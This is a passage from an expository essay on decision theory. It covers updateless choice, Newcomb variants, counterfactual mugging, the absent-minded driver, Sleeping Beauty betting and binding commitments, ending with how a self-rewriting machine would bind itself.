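to the policy's expected logarithmic score. An updated agent maximises only the part in brackets, but the factor of 1/2 makes no difference. The best *q* satisfies 4(1 − *q*) = 5*q*, so both methods give 4/9.

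With logarithms to base 2, an agent whose probability for red is always the proportion of red among the remaining balls scores −7.98 in total, because its predictions together give each of the 252 equally likely orders of colours a probability of 1/252. An agent that ignored the draws and always said 1/2 would score −10.

An agent's acts can also affect what it observes later, as when a doctor orders a test. The simple sum then no longer applies, but without a predictor the two methods still agree if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the well-known result that, for an expected-utility maximiser with perfect recall, a plan is best in advance if and only if the agent following it never reaches a point where another plan looks better.

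### When someone predicts the policy

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside both boxes before choosing. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the million there, and otherwise leaves it empty. If the predictor is always right, the four policies have these results:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | What the agent sees | What the agent gets |
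|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take only the large box | Take both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | Empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

An agent that updates on seeing the million compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one. CDT and EDT agents take both, because they can already see the contents. But the predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so such an agent gets only $1,000. A policy of taking one box lowers the payoff by $1,000 when the agent sees the million, but raises the probability of seeing it from 0 to 1.

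If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both can expect 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

The best policy also depends on which choice the predictor forecasts. Suppose it fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box *empty*. With a perfect predictor, the best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds the large box full and gets $1,001,000, because it would leave the $1,000 behind if the box were empty, even though that choice looks foolish.

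In the counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy affects a payoff instead of the probability of an observation. If Omega's forecast is right with probability *a*, paying is the better policy when (2*a* − 1) × 10,000 exceeds 100, so the threshold is again 0.505. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is higher than that of refusing by $950 at an accuracy of 60% and by $3,950 at 90%. An agent that has updated on tails expects paying to lose it $100 at any accuracy.

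A predictor's overall success rate can be misleading, because the reason to pay depends on how much more often it forecasts payment for payers than for refusers. If 99% of people pay, a predictor that always forecasts payment is right 99% of the time, but its forecasts give nobody a reason to pay.

*Counterfactual Mugging*, the LessWrong summary of the problem, describes a similar card game by the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Player A draws a card that is high or low and may show it. Player B, who can predict how A plays, then estimates the probability that the card is high. Suppose the two cards are equally likely and A loses the square of B's estimate, in dollars. Once A has drawn a low card, showing it loses nothing. But if A always shows low cards, B will know that a hidden card is high, and A will lose $1 whenever the card is high. Showing low cards costs A $0.50 on average, while hiding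 every card keeps B's estimate at one half and costs only $0.25. Garrabrant prefers this game to the mugging, which feels like a trick, because the players create the difficulty themselves by wanting to withhold information.

The game also shows when an updateless agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. According to Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), the agent does this whenever it is best according to its prior, and may refuse when others could exploit the dependence. Reacting to the colours in the urn raises the score and nobody exploits it, but reacting to a low card in the card game reveals when the agent has a high one.

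### Who receives the benefit

The LessWrong post *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems by who benefits from the policy. In an "all-upside" problem, the policy benefits the agent in its current situation. In a "mixed-upside" problem, the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes are real.

The post's all-upside example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and could work out the forecast. A predictor that knows this may expect the agent to treat the forecast as settled and take both boxes. An agent that decides on one box without relying on the calculation gets the million. The counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside problem because an agent that pays after tails just loses $100. The LessWrong summary contrasts it with the ordinary Newcomb's problem and with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which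 a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay later.

In mixed-upside problems, the case for the policy depends entirely on the prior. Someone who had given heads a probability of 0.1% should refuse Omega, and nothing the agent sees after tails can show that 50% was the better prior. The post suggests that a theory might need separate methods for all-upside and mixed-upside problems, with strong guarantees for the first and messier compromises for the second.

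A commenter replies that in both kinds of problem the gains go to other possible selves. In the commenter's view, they differ because after tails the agent exists whatever it decides, whereas in the Newcomb example a different decision could mean that its situation never arose. Which kind of problem transparent Newcomb is depends on the predictor. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that is going to take both boxes can't be looking at a million dollars. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, such an agent may see the million, and it will then leave with $1,000 more than a one-boxer in the same position.

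The LessWrong writers Chris Leong and cousin_it independently devised a symmetrical version of the mugging called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks the agent for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result.

| Policy | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
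| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An updated agent never pays and gets nothing, while an updateless one gets $9,900 however the coin lands. So a critic of updateless choice can't object that paying leaves the agent worse off in the actual world than never paying. The critic can still point out that after heads, refusing saves $100 if what the agent would have done after tails is already fixed. Defecting in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma is tempting for the same reason.

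### The absent-minded driver

The methods can also disagree without a predictor, if the agent forgets what it has done. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same to him, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

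The driver can't plan to leave at the second exit, because "I am at a junction" is the only observation he will make. But he can choose a probability *p* of continuing at any junction. He then gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, always exiting is worth 0, and tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein show that acting at random can be strictly better than every fixed plan only if the agent can face the same situation twice on one path, as it can here.

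Now suppose the driver is at a junction. Under the best plan, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so it seems reasonable to give the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He reconsiders his plan, assuming that the value of *p* he picks now will apply at both junctions. If he is at the first junction, a plan is worth 4*p* − 3*p*² as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is therefore

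3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. By this calculation, the old plan is worth 1.6 and the new one is worth 1.8. But if he changed his plan this way on every trip, he would average only 1, compared with 4/3 if he had kept to the original.

This is puzzling because nothing has happened to justify a change. He knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and his preferences are the same. The conflict is even sharper if he can't randomise. His best plan is then to continue, but at a junction he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting looks worth 2 and continuing only 1. Yet if he always exits at junctions, he must be at the first one, where he ought to continue.

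A driver who always reconsiders both junctions together can settle only on a plan that still looks best given the beliefs it implies, which is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, when evaluated from the bar, which is less than the plan he started with.

A commenter on a LessWrong post about the problem argues that the driver's calculation goes wrong by counting some trips twice. If he passes the first exit, he makes the calculation at both junctions but collects only one payoff.

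Counting a trip twice makes sense when each visit to a junction has its own payoff. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, describes a passenger who can buy lottery tickets on a trip like this. Its figures fit a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each junction, and $30 tickets that win $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip, a ticket is worth only $25. At a junction, the passenger assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first one, so a ticket is worth 100 × (2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2) = $33.33. A passenger who buys at every junction loses $30 half the time, loses $60 a quarter of the time and gains $140 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5. The passenger is right to buy, because trips that pass the first exit bring a second ticket.

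### What the driver can change at a junction

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at a junction can decide only what to do there, and must take his choice at the other junction as given. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one, his options are worth:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

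He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had also considered this approach, and they prove that any plan that is best in advance passes this test.

Passing the test is weak support for a plan, however, because an indifferent driver has no more reason to continue with probability 2/3 than with any other probability. Dai points out in a 2009 post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that in some problems several plans pass, but only one of them is best from the start. If the driver can't randomise, no plan passes. When he expects to continue at the other junction, exiting has an expected payoff of 2 and continuing has 1, so he would rather exit. When he expects to exit there, continuing has an expected payoff of 4 and exiting has 0, so he would rather continue.

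In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein see no reason to rule out a change of plan that covers later junctions, an idea Aumann, Hart and Perry had called a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what mysterious process leads a driver to think that changing his act now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. The disagreement is much like the one between CDT and EDT, because holding the driver's act at the other junction fixed means ignoring whatever his present choice indicates about it.

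Piccione and Rubinstein also discuss a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa to treat the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. This gives the right plan when both behave alike. But it allows one agent to exit and the other to continue, for an expected payoff of 2, which no actual driver could achieve.

Dai asks why the driver doesn't just remember or recalculate the best plan at every junction and carry it out. An updateless agent does this, and never needs to estimate the probability of being at the first junction. In Dai's program, the decision procedure receives a random input at each junction, and the best procedure returns "exit" for one third of the possible inputs. Dai suspects that Aumann, Hart and Perry passed over this solution partly because the probability of being at the first junction seems like it should matter.

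### Beliefs about where one is

The driver's 3/5 depends on a disputed view about how to assign probabilities to one's own location. The dispute is usually illustrated with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, because she always knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say one third, because if the experiment is repeated many times, about a third of awakenings follow heads.

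*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a general formula for thirding. The probability of being at a particular point is the chance of reaching it, divided by the expected number of times the agent will face a situation that looks the same. For the driver at the first junction, this is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. A halfer divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the junctions on that trip, which gives the first junction 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. With that belief, the expected payoff is 5/3 for continuing and 4/3 for exiting, even if the driver's policy at the other junction is held fixed, so the best plan no longer passes the test proposed by Aumann, Hart and Perry.

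Betting arguments against halfers have a similar form. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that, in Beauty's case, would pay $1.10 at each awakening after heads and cost $1 at each awakening after tails. A halfer who considers each bet on its own accepts it. Since she bets twice after tails, she gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, for an average loss of $0.45.

The result depends on her decision theory as well as her beliefs. Suppose that on each awakening, she can accept a bet that wins *W* dollars if the coin landed tails and loses $100 if it landed heads. On Sunday, the expected value of a policy of accepting is 1/2 × 2*W* − 1/2 × 100, which is positive if *W* is more than 50. A CDT agent considers only her current bet. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way on any other awakening, so she counts both bets if the coin landed tails.

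| Decision theory and belief | Value she gives to accepting | Accepts if *W* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, thirder | 2/3 × *W* − 1/3 × 100 | 50 |
| CDT, halfer | 1/2 × *W* − 1/2 × 100 | 100 |
| EDT, thirder | 2/3 × 2*W* − 1/3 × 100 | 25 |
| EDT, halfer | 1/2 × 2*W* − 1/2 × 100 | 50 |

A halfer who follows CDT turns down bets that would make money, and a thirder who follows EDT accepts bets that lose money. Halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT bet in line with the best policy, so these bets alone can't show whether halfers or thirders are right.

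Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected payout, as judged in advance, in games he calls additive. In these games, each choice adds its own amount to the payoff, and no choice affects how often she wakes or what she knows when she does. The proof resembles the argument for Dai's urn. A thirder weights each awakening by the prior probability of the coin result that leads to it, so at every awakening she maximises one part of the sum she would have maximised on Sunday.

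Outside additive games, an agent can do badly even when nobody disputes its beliefs. In Conitzer's "Three Awakenings", which involves no coin, Beauty wakes three times without remembering the other awakenings, and each time presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. She assumes that she does the same thing on the other two awakenings. Pressing Right now therefore raises her payout from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on those, and from nothing to $100 if she presses Right on them. A CDT agent therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have earned $200.

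Conitzer then adds a coin that has a 99% chance of leading to this game and a 1% chance of leading to one that pays $100 for each press of Left. A Beauty who mixes up the two probabilities will press Left and earn more than one who gets them right. So beliefs that lead to the best policy may still be wrong.

Some of the difficulty arises because Beauty assumes that her other two choices are the same. If she can randomise, the best policy in Three Awakenings is to press Right with a probability of about 0.146, which is worth about $221. A CDT agent who follows this policy on the other awakenings is indifferent between the two buttons, just as the driver was between his options.

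### Predictors as copies of the agent

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a CDT agent's beliefs about its location could also lead it to the best policy when someone predicts its choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might think it is a simulation the predictor is running to make the forecast. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the agent gives this a probability of one half, the expected value of one-boxing is higher by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

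The same reasoning works in the mugging. Suppose after heads, Omega makes its forecast by simulating the agent being told that the coin landed tails. By a thirder's count, an agent that is asked to pay is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. If the simulation cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss.

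We can model a less reliable predictor as one that simulates the agent only some of the time. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 75% of the time, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and one of two-boxing $251,000. Such a predictor could toss a coin, simulate the agent after tails, and fill the box at random after heads. The agent then makes one choice after heads and two after tails, which is the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. A thirder assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4.

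Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to cases in which nobody literally simulates the agent. For each policy the agent might have, a function gives the probabilities of what a predictor or similar agent will do. If this function is differentiable, so that small changes in the policy have smoothly varying effects, there are always beliefs about location under which CDT permits the best policy. Under these beliefs, the advantage a CDT agent sees in shifting towards an act is proportional to the rate at which the shift raises the policy's expected utility, and at the best policy no small shift raises it.

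But CDT may permit other policies for the same reason. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does and has to cooperate on two separate awakenings for it to count. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88. CDT with the simulation beliefs also permits her to always defect, or to cooperate with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. She can single out 0.88 only by comparing the three policies from the earlier standpoint.

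If the function has sudden jumps, the method can fail completely. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which no acceptable theory of location makes CDT permit the best policy. An acceptable theory must let the agent think it might be any exact copy of itself that may exist, and must not place the agent in situations that have no chance of arising.

These beliefs are hard to justify independently of the policy. Someone whose choice a psychologist predicts from a questionnaire has little reason to think she might be inside the psychologist's head, except that this belief would support the policy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as it does. But one must already know how the forecast depends on the policy to work out which beliefs to assign.

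### Deciding without probabilities of location

Another approach is to do without such probabilities. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that people can agree on what Beauty should do without agreeing on what probability she should assign to heads. His theory uses only the coin's ordinary probabilities, Beauty's preferences, and the fact that identical copies make identical decisions. He describes it as a special case of updateless decision theory for problems of this kind.

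Beauty's decision then depends on how much she cares about her other copies. Suppose each copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and all the copies make the same choice. A ticket bought for *c* dollars gains 1 − *c* after tails and loses *c* after heads.

| What she cares about | Value of buying | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| The total gain of all copies | 1/2 × 2(1 − *c*) − 1/2 × *c* | $0.67 |
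| The average gain per copy | 1/2 × (1 − *c*) − 1/2 × *c* | $0.50 |

The first Beauty bets as if tails had a probability of 2/3, and the second as if it had a probability of 1/2, although they agree about all the facts. How much a selfish Beauty should pay depends on whether she counts her other copies as herself. Armstrong objects that the betting arguments for thirding by Christopher Hitchcock and Rachael Briggs rely on an undefended assumption about how much the copies value each other.

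Armstrong also discusses a version in which there is no Beauty on Sunday and the coin toss decides whether one or two copies are created, so they have no earlier self who could have chosen a policy. He applies a principle that agents facing identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike however their situations came about. To support it, he imagines a Beauty who has forgotten her life before Monday and can pay to have the memories restored while she decides. He says she shouldn't pay, because the memories are irrelevant to her choice. If he is right, the new copies should act on the policy that an ordinary Beauty with the same preferences would have chosen on Sunday.

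Armstrong claims only that agents who follow his theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal account of rational choice. The theory also doesn't settle the original question of how confident Beauty should be in heads, so a halfer and a thirder can both accept his advice about tickets and still disagree about that probability.

### Preferences that violate expected utility

The argument for agreement also assumes that a policy's value is a sum of separate terms weighted by their probabilities. This assumption fails for agents that violate the independence axiom, which is why they may want to abandon a plan partway through.

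The cautious person from Buchak's theory weights a possible improvement by the square of its probability. Suppose this person tosses a fair coin and gets $1,000 on heads. On tails, the person can take $400 or toss a second fair coin for $1,000 or nothing.

| When the person decides | Take $400 | Toss the second coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 400 + 0.25 × 600 = $550 | 0.5625 × 1,000 = $562.50 |
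| After the first coin lands tails | $400 | 0.25 × 1,000 = $250 |

The person plans to toss the second coin but would prefer the $400 once the first has landed tails. The case involves no predictor and no memory loss. Before the first toss, planning to toss the second coin raises an already good chance of $1,000 from 1/2 to 3/4, and this person gives that increase a weight of 0.3125. After tails, tossing the second coin raises the chance from 0 to 1/2, which is a bigger increase, but the person gives it a weight of only 0.25.

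## Whether to keep a commitment the earlier self made

The cautious person planned to toss a second coin but no longer wants to once the first has landed tails. This person really made a plan, whereas Nesov's agent can only imagine an earlier standpoint. Philosophers disagree about whether a plan, a promise or a firm resolution gives an agent reason to do something it would now rather not do.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

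In a case from Derek Parfit, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only other driver nearby a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. The man can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he will break his promise. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert.

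Parfit argues that the man can't save himself by deciding to pay, even though making that decision would be good for him, because nobody can decide to do something they know they won't do. This man knows that he will keep the money when the time comes.

Suppose getting home is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and the reward is $1,000. If the driver judges travellers correctly with probability *q*, a traveller who would pay can expect 999,000*q* dollars, and one who wouldn't can expect 1,000,000(1 − *q*). Being someone who pays is better if *q* is greater than about 0.50025, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

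Barnett points out that the driver leaves both CDT and EDT agents behind, because each would conclude once home that paying was a pure loss. An agent that follows Barnett's policy-based theory sets aside the observation that it is already home and pays, so the driver rescues it. Barnett argues that a rational agent should be able to make believable promises because making and keeping this one makes the agent's life go best.

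Barnett uses the case to support paying in the counterfactual mugging. But one can accept that the traveller should pay and deny that the agent should pay Omega, because the traveller has had the ride, while the agent has received nothing.

### Three ways of handling a plan

An agent can decide afresh at every step, without asking whether it will carry out its present plan. It can also predict its later choices and pick the best plan among those it expects to carry out, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. Or it can pick the best plan and stick to it, even when it would otherwise prefer to do something else. McClennen calls this resolute choice.

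The cautious person's gamble separates the three if someone offers $555 for it before the first toss:

| Way of handling plans | Before the first toss | If the first coin lands tails | Value before the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | Turns down the $555 | Takes the $400 | $550 |
| Sophisticated choice | Accepts the $555 | – | $555 |
| Resolute choice | Turns down the $555 | Tosses the second coin | $562.50 |

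The person who decides afresh turns down the $555 because the plan of tossing twice looks better, then abandons that plan and ends up with something worth less than the offer. The sophisticated person expects to abandon the plan, and so sells for $555. Only the resolute person gets the plan's full value, but to get it they must give up $400 for a gamble that by then seems worth $250.

In the desert, sophisticated choice is no better than deciding afresh. A sophisticated traveller knows that he won't pay, so he can't sincerely promise to. He could look for a way to make paying worthwhile later, such as leaving the driver a watch worth more than the reward as security. A resolute traveller can sincerely promise to pay without leaving any security.

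However, resolve helps only agents who will carry out their plans. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best plan is to go and not drink, but she would not carry it out, so she should stay at home. A defender of resolute choice can agree, because the alcoholic has good evidence that she will give in. The dispute is about whether it is rational for an agent to carry out its plan when it is fully able to do so.

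In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier holds that the right way to deliberate is whichever way best serves the aim of making one's life go as well as possible. A traveller who judges each act separately stays in the desert, while one who judges the promise and the payment together gets home, so by this standard it is rational to pay. An opponent can reply that the traveller has the same aim once he is home, and that keeping the $1,000 will then serve it better than paying. Gauthier has a good argument that judging whole courses of action is a useful habit, but he still needs the premise that an act is rational if a useful habit of deliberation leads to it.

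### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) tests that premise with a reward for an intention alone. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You can then change your mind and not drink.

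Planning to form the intention, collect the money and then pour the toxin away does not work, because someone who plans to pour it away does not intend to drink it. The contract also rules out forcing yourself, for example by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

Kavka explains the difficulty by saying that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. The billionaire has given you an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and you know that tomorrow you will have a good reason not to. You can't intend something at will, just as you can't believe it at will. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational people could not form this intention just by deciding to.

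Some philosophers think a rational person can intend to drink the toxin, because drinking it is rational if intending to drink it is. Levy rejects two arguments for this view in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. One is Gauthier's appeal to rational self-interest. The other treats the intention as a promise to oneself, but Levy denies that it is one. Even a real promise to oneself might not help, since the person who made it can usually cancel it. Kavka allows that it would work for the unusual people who take pride in never cancelling such promises.

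A resolute agent would collect the million and then drink the toxin and spend a day in pain. Defenders of resoluteness can say that the money is worth the pain, and that agents who wouldn't drink don't get the money. But this case is harder for them than the hitchhiker, because pouring away the toxin wrongs nobody. A traveller who refuses to pay cheats the person who saved his life, so part of the appeal of paying may be moral.

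The scanner also differs from a predictor in that it detects what you intend at midnight, not what you will do. If you sincerely intended to drink and then an argument changed your mind over breakfast, you would have both the money and your health. You could not have planned this, but once it has happened, it is hard to see what mistake you would be making by not drinking. This could not happen with a predictor that foresees the act itself.

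### Rational irrationality

Parfit thinks it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, as the father facing the robber does when he takes the drug that makes him insane. Parfit uses the case to reject the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. The father would be foolish to cure himself while the robber is in the house, but Parfit thinks it is still irrational for him to beg an armed man to kill his children.

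Another of Parfit's cases avoids the possible objection that a drugged man isn't choosing anything. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and at those times she would be happier if she stopped. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. Kate believes that only her own happiness matters to her interests and that it is irrational to act against them. She can consistently say that it is rational to keep the desire, even though it sometimes leads her to overwork, which is irrational, because she is happier overall with it.

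Parfit would say something similar about the traveller. If the self-interest theory is correct, and one should always serve one's own interests, it would be rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy, perhaps even by making himself believe that keeping costly promises is rational. This would not show that the belief is true. The belief is false if the self-interest theory is correct, and if the theory is wrong, its recommendation to acquire the belief is no evidence that the belief is true. Parfit allows that there may be other grounds for thinking that we should keep such promises.

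This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the self-interest theory for single acts and tries to derive promise-keeping from it. It has less force against Barnett, who holds from the start that one should judge an act by the policy it belongs to. In the robbery case, the robber fears that the father will report his getaway car's number. Barnett says that a policy-based agent would keep quiet even if it had somehow survived without taking the drug. The agent takes the drug because the robber, unlike the driver in the desert, can't otherwise tell what sort of agent he is dealing with.

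### Satan's Apple and the means to bind oneself

Perhaps there is nothing wrong with deciding afresh, and agents who do badly simply lack a way to bind themselves in advance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend standard decision theory along these lines, using cases with infinitely many choices.

In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the next 30 seconds later, the next 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered her every piece within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10.

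Eve thinks that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the others, refusing this one won't prevent her expulsion. If she is going to accept only finitely many, accepting one more won't get her expelled. Either way, accepting the piece makes her better off by its size. This is true of every piece, so she accepts them all, even though she can foresee that she will end up with 1 − 10 = −9.

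Eve could escape by binding herself at the start to take, say, the first ten pieces, which are worth 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. No number of pieces is best, because one more is always slightly better, so she has to settle for a number that is good enough. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that being able to bind oneself can be extremely useful, and that being unable to is not irrational. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

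Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". It could mean having extra options, such as a button Eve can press to get the same outcome as following a certain plan to the end, or it could mean having the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. He argues that the defence needs the extra options, because willpower would not help an agent who follows standard decision theory. If such an agent plans what the theory recommends, it gets what it would have got anyway. If it plans something else, it would have to stop following the theory to carry out the plan.

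This makes the defence easier to attack. An Eve with a button faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't help an Eve without one. Meacham compares the defence with a reply that some causal decision theorists have made about a man trying to avoid Death. Death has already predicted whether the man will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will be waiting there. As soon as the man decides on one city, he has reason to prefer the other. If he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have an even chance of surviving. But a man with such a coin is in a much better position than the man in the story, so we learn little from his prospects about what the man without a coin should do.

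In a version by Reed Richter, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from either, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside. Each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is there, so under CDT he turns back. He wanders for four hours, thirsty and tired, then hurries to the nearer city. He too could avoid this by binding himself, and his case doesn't involve infinitely many choices.

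Meacham accepts that a theory shouldn't be blamed for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But other theories do avoid these results. His own lets Eve stop after some number of pieces, and the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen require her to stop if she has planned to. A defender of standard theory could reasonably reply that Eve would be irrational to refuse a piece that is sure to leave her better off. But that reply relies on a judgement about the single act, and the lack of a button to bind her doesn't support it.

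The Binding Principle is also awkward for defenders of CDT. Critics of CDT ask why its followers end up poor in Newcomb's problem, and one answer is that EDT agents end up poor elsewhere. Suppose the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. An EDT agent would rather win $2 than $1 if told it will win, and rather lose $1 than $2 if told it will lose, so it always bets on the Red Sox. Over ten games it can expect to lose $7, while a CDT agent, which always bets on the Yankees, can expect to gain $7.

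An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing from the predictor would bet on the Yankees, so the Binding Principle excuses its losses. The principle doesn't excuse the CDT agent's losses in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, because the agent can't affect the forecast by binding itself. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore can't answer the critics this way.

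*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* argues that if neither binding nor any other solution to Eve's predicament works, "money pump" arguments are invalid. Philosophers often use these arguments to claim that certain preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. Eve is open to this kind of exploitation, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

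### Acting as though one had committed

Even if an agent should keep the commitments it has made, it shouldn't always act on commitments it would have been wise to make but didn't. The gym case is a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is rational to act as though one has. The best plan was to preregister and then join, but someone who probably didn't preregister shouldn't join.

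Barnett avoids the mistake by comparing only policies that differ in the present act. A critic could object that this defines the policies too coarsely. If Barnett compared "preregister and join" with "don't preregister but join", the first would rank higher, and the agent would always join. Barnett replies that an agent certain to follow such a detailed policy would know whether it had preregistered. Since the person in the example doesn't know, her preregistration can't be part of the policy she is now choosing. Barnett concludes that the principle applies only to agents that are not genuinely uncertain about what they did in the past.

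That restriction is not quite enough. Someone who is certain that she never preregistered has no uncertainty about her past, yet she would lose $50 by joining. Barnett's calculation gives the right answer here, but the restriction doesn't explain why. A better explanation is that the discount never depended on whether she would join. If the gym had instead given the discount to exactly the people it foresaw would join, a policy of joining would be worth $50, whether or not she had filled in a form. The hitchhiker's payment is like this, because the driver's decision depends on what the hitchhiker will do at home.

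### What an agent would rewrite itself to become

A machine that can edit its own code can bind itself without resolve or a contract. Even if it doesn't know which problems it will face, it can rewrite itself to do, in any of them, whatever it would have wanted to commit to at the time of the rewrite. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls the result "Son of CDT" or "Son of EDT", depending on which theory the machine followed when it rewrote itself.

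A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem has a strong incentive to rewrite itself as a one-boxer if the predictor hasn't yet examined it. Doing so raises its payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so it should be willing to pay almost $999,000 for the change. But it has no reason to become a one-boxer in problems where the forecast already exists, since nothing it does now can affect that forecast.

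Suppose a machine rewrites itself on Tuesday, and on Thursday Omega tosses its coin, gets tails and asks for $100. What the machine does depends on when Omega made its forecast:

| Date of Omega's forecast | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, after the rewrite | Pays | Pays |
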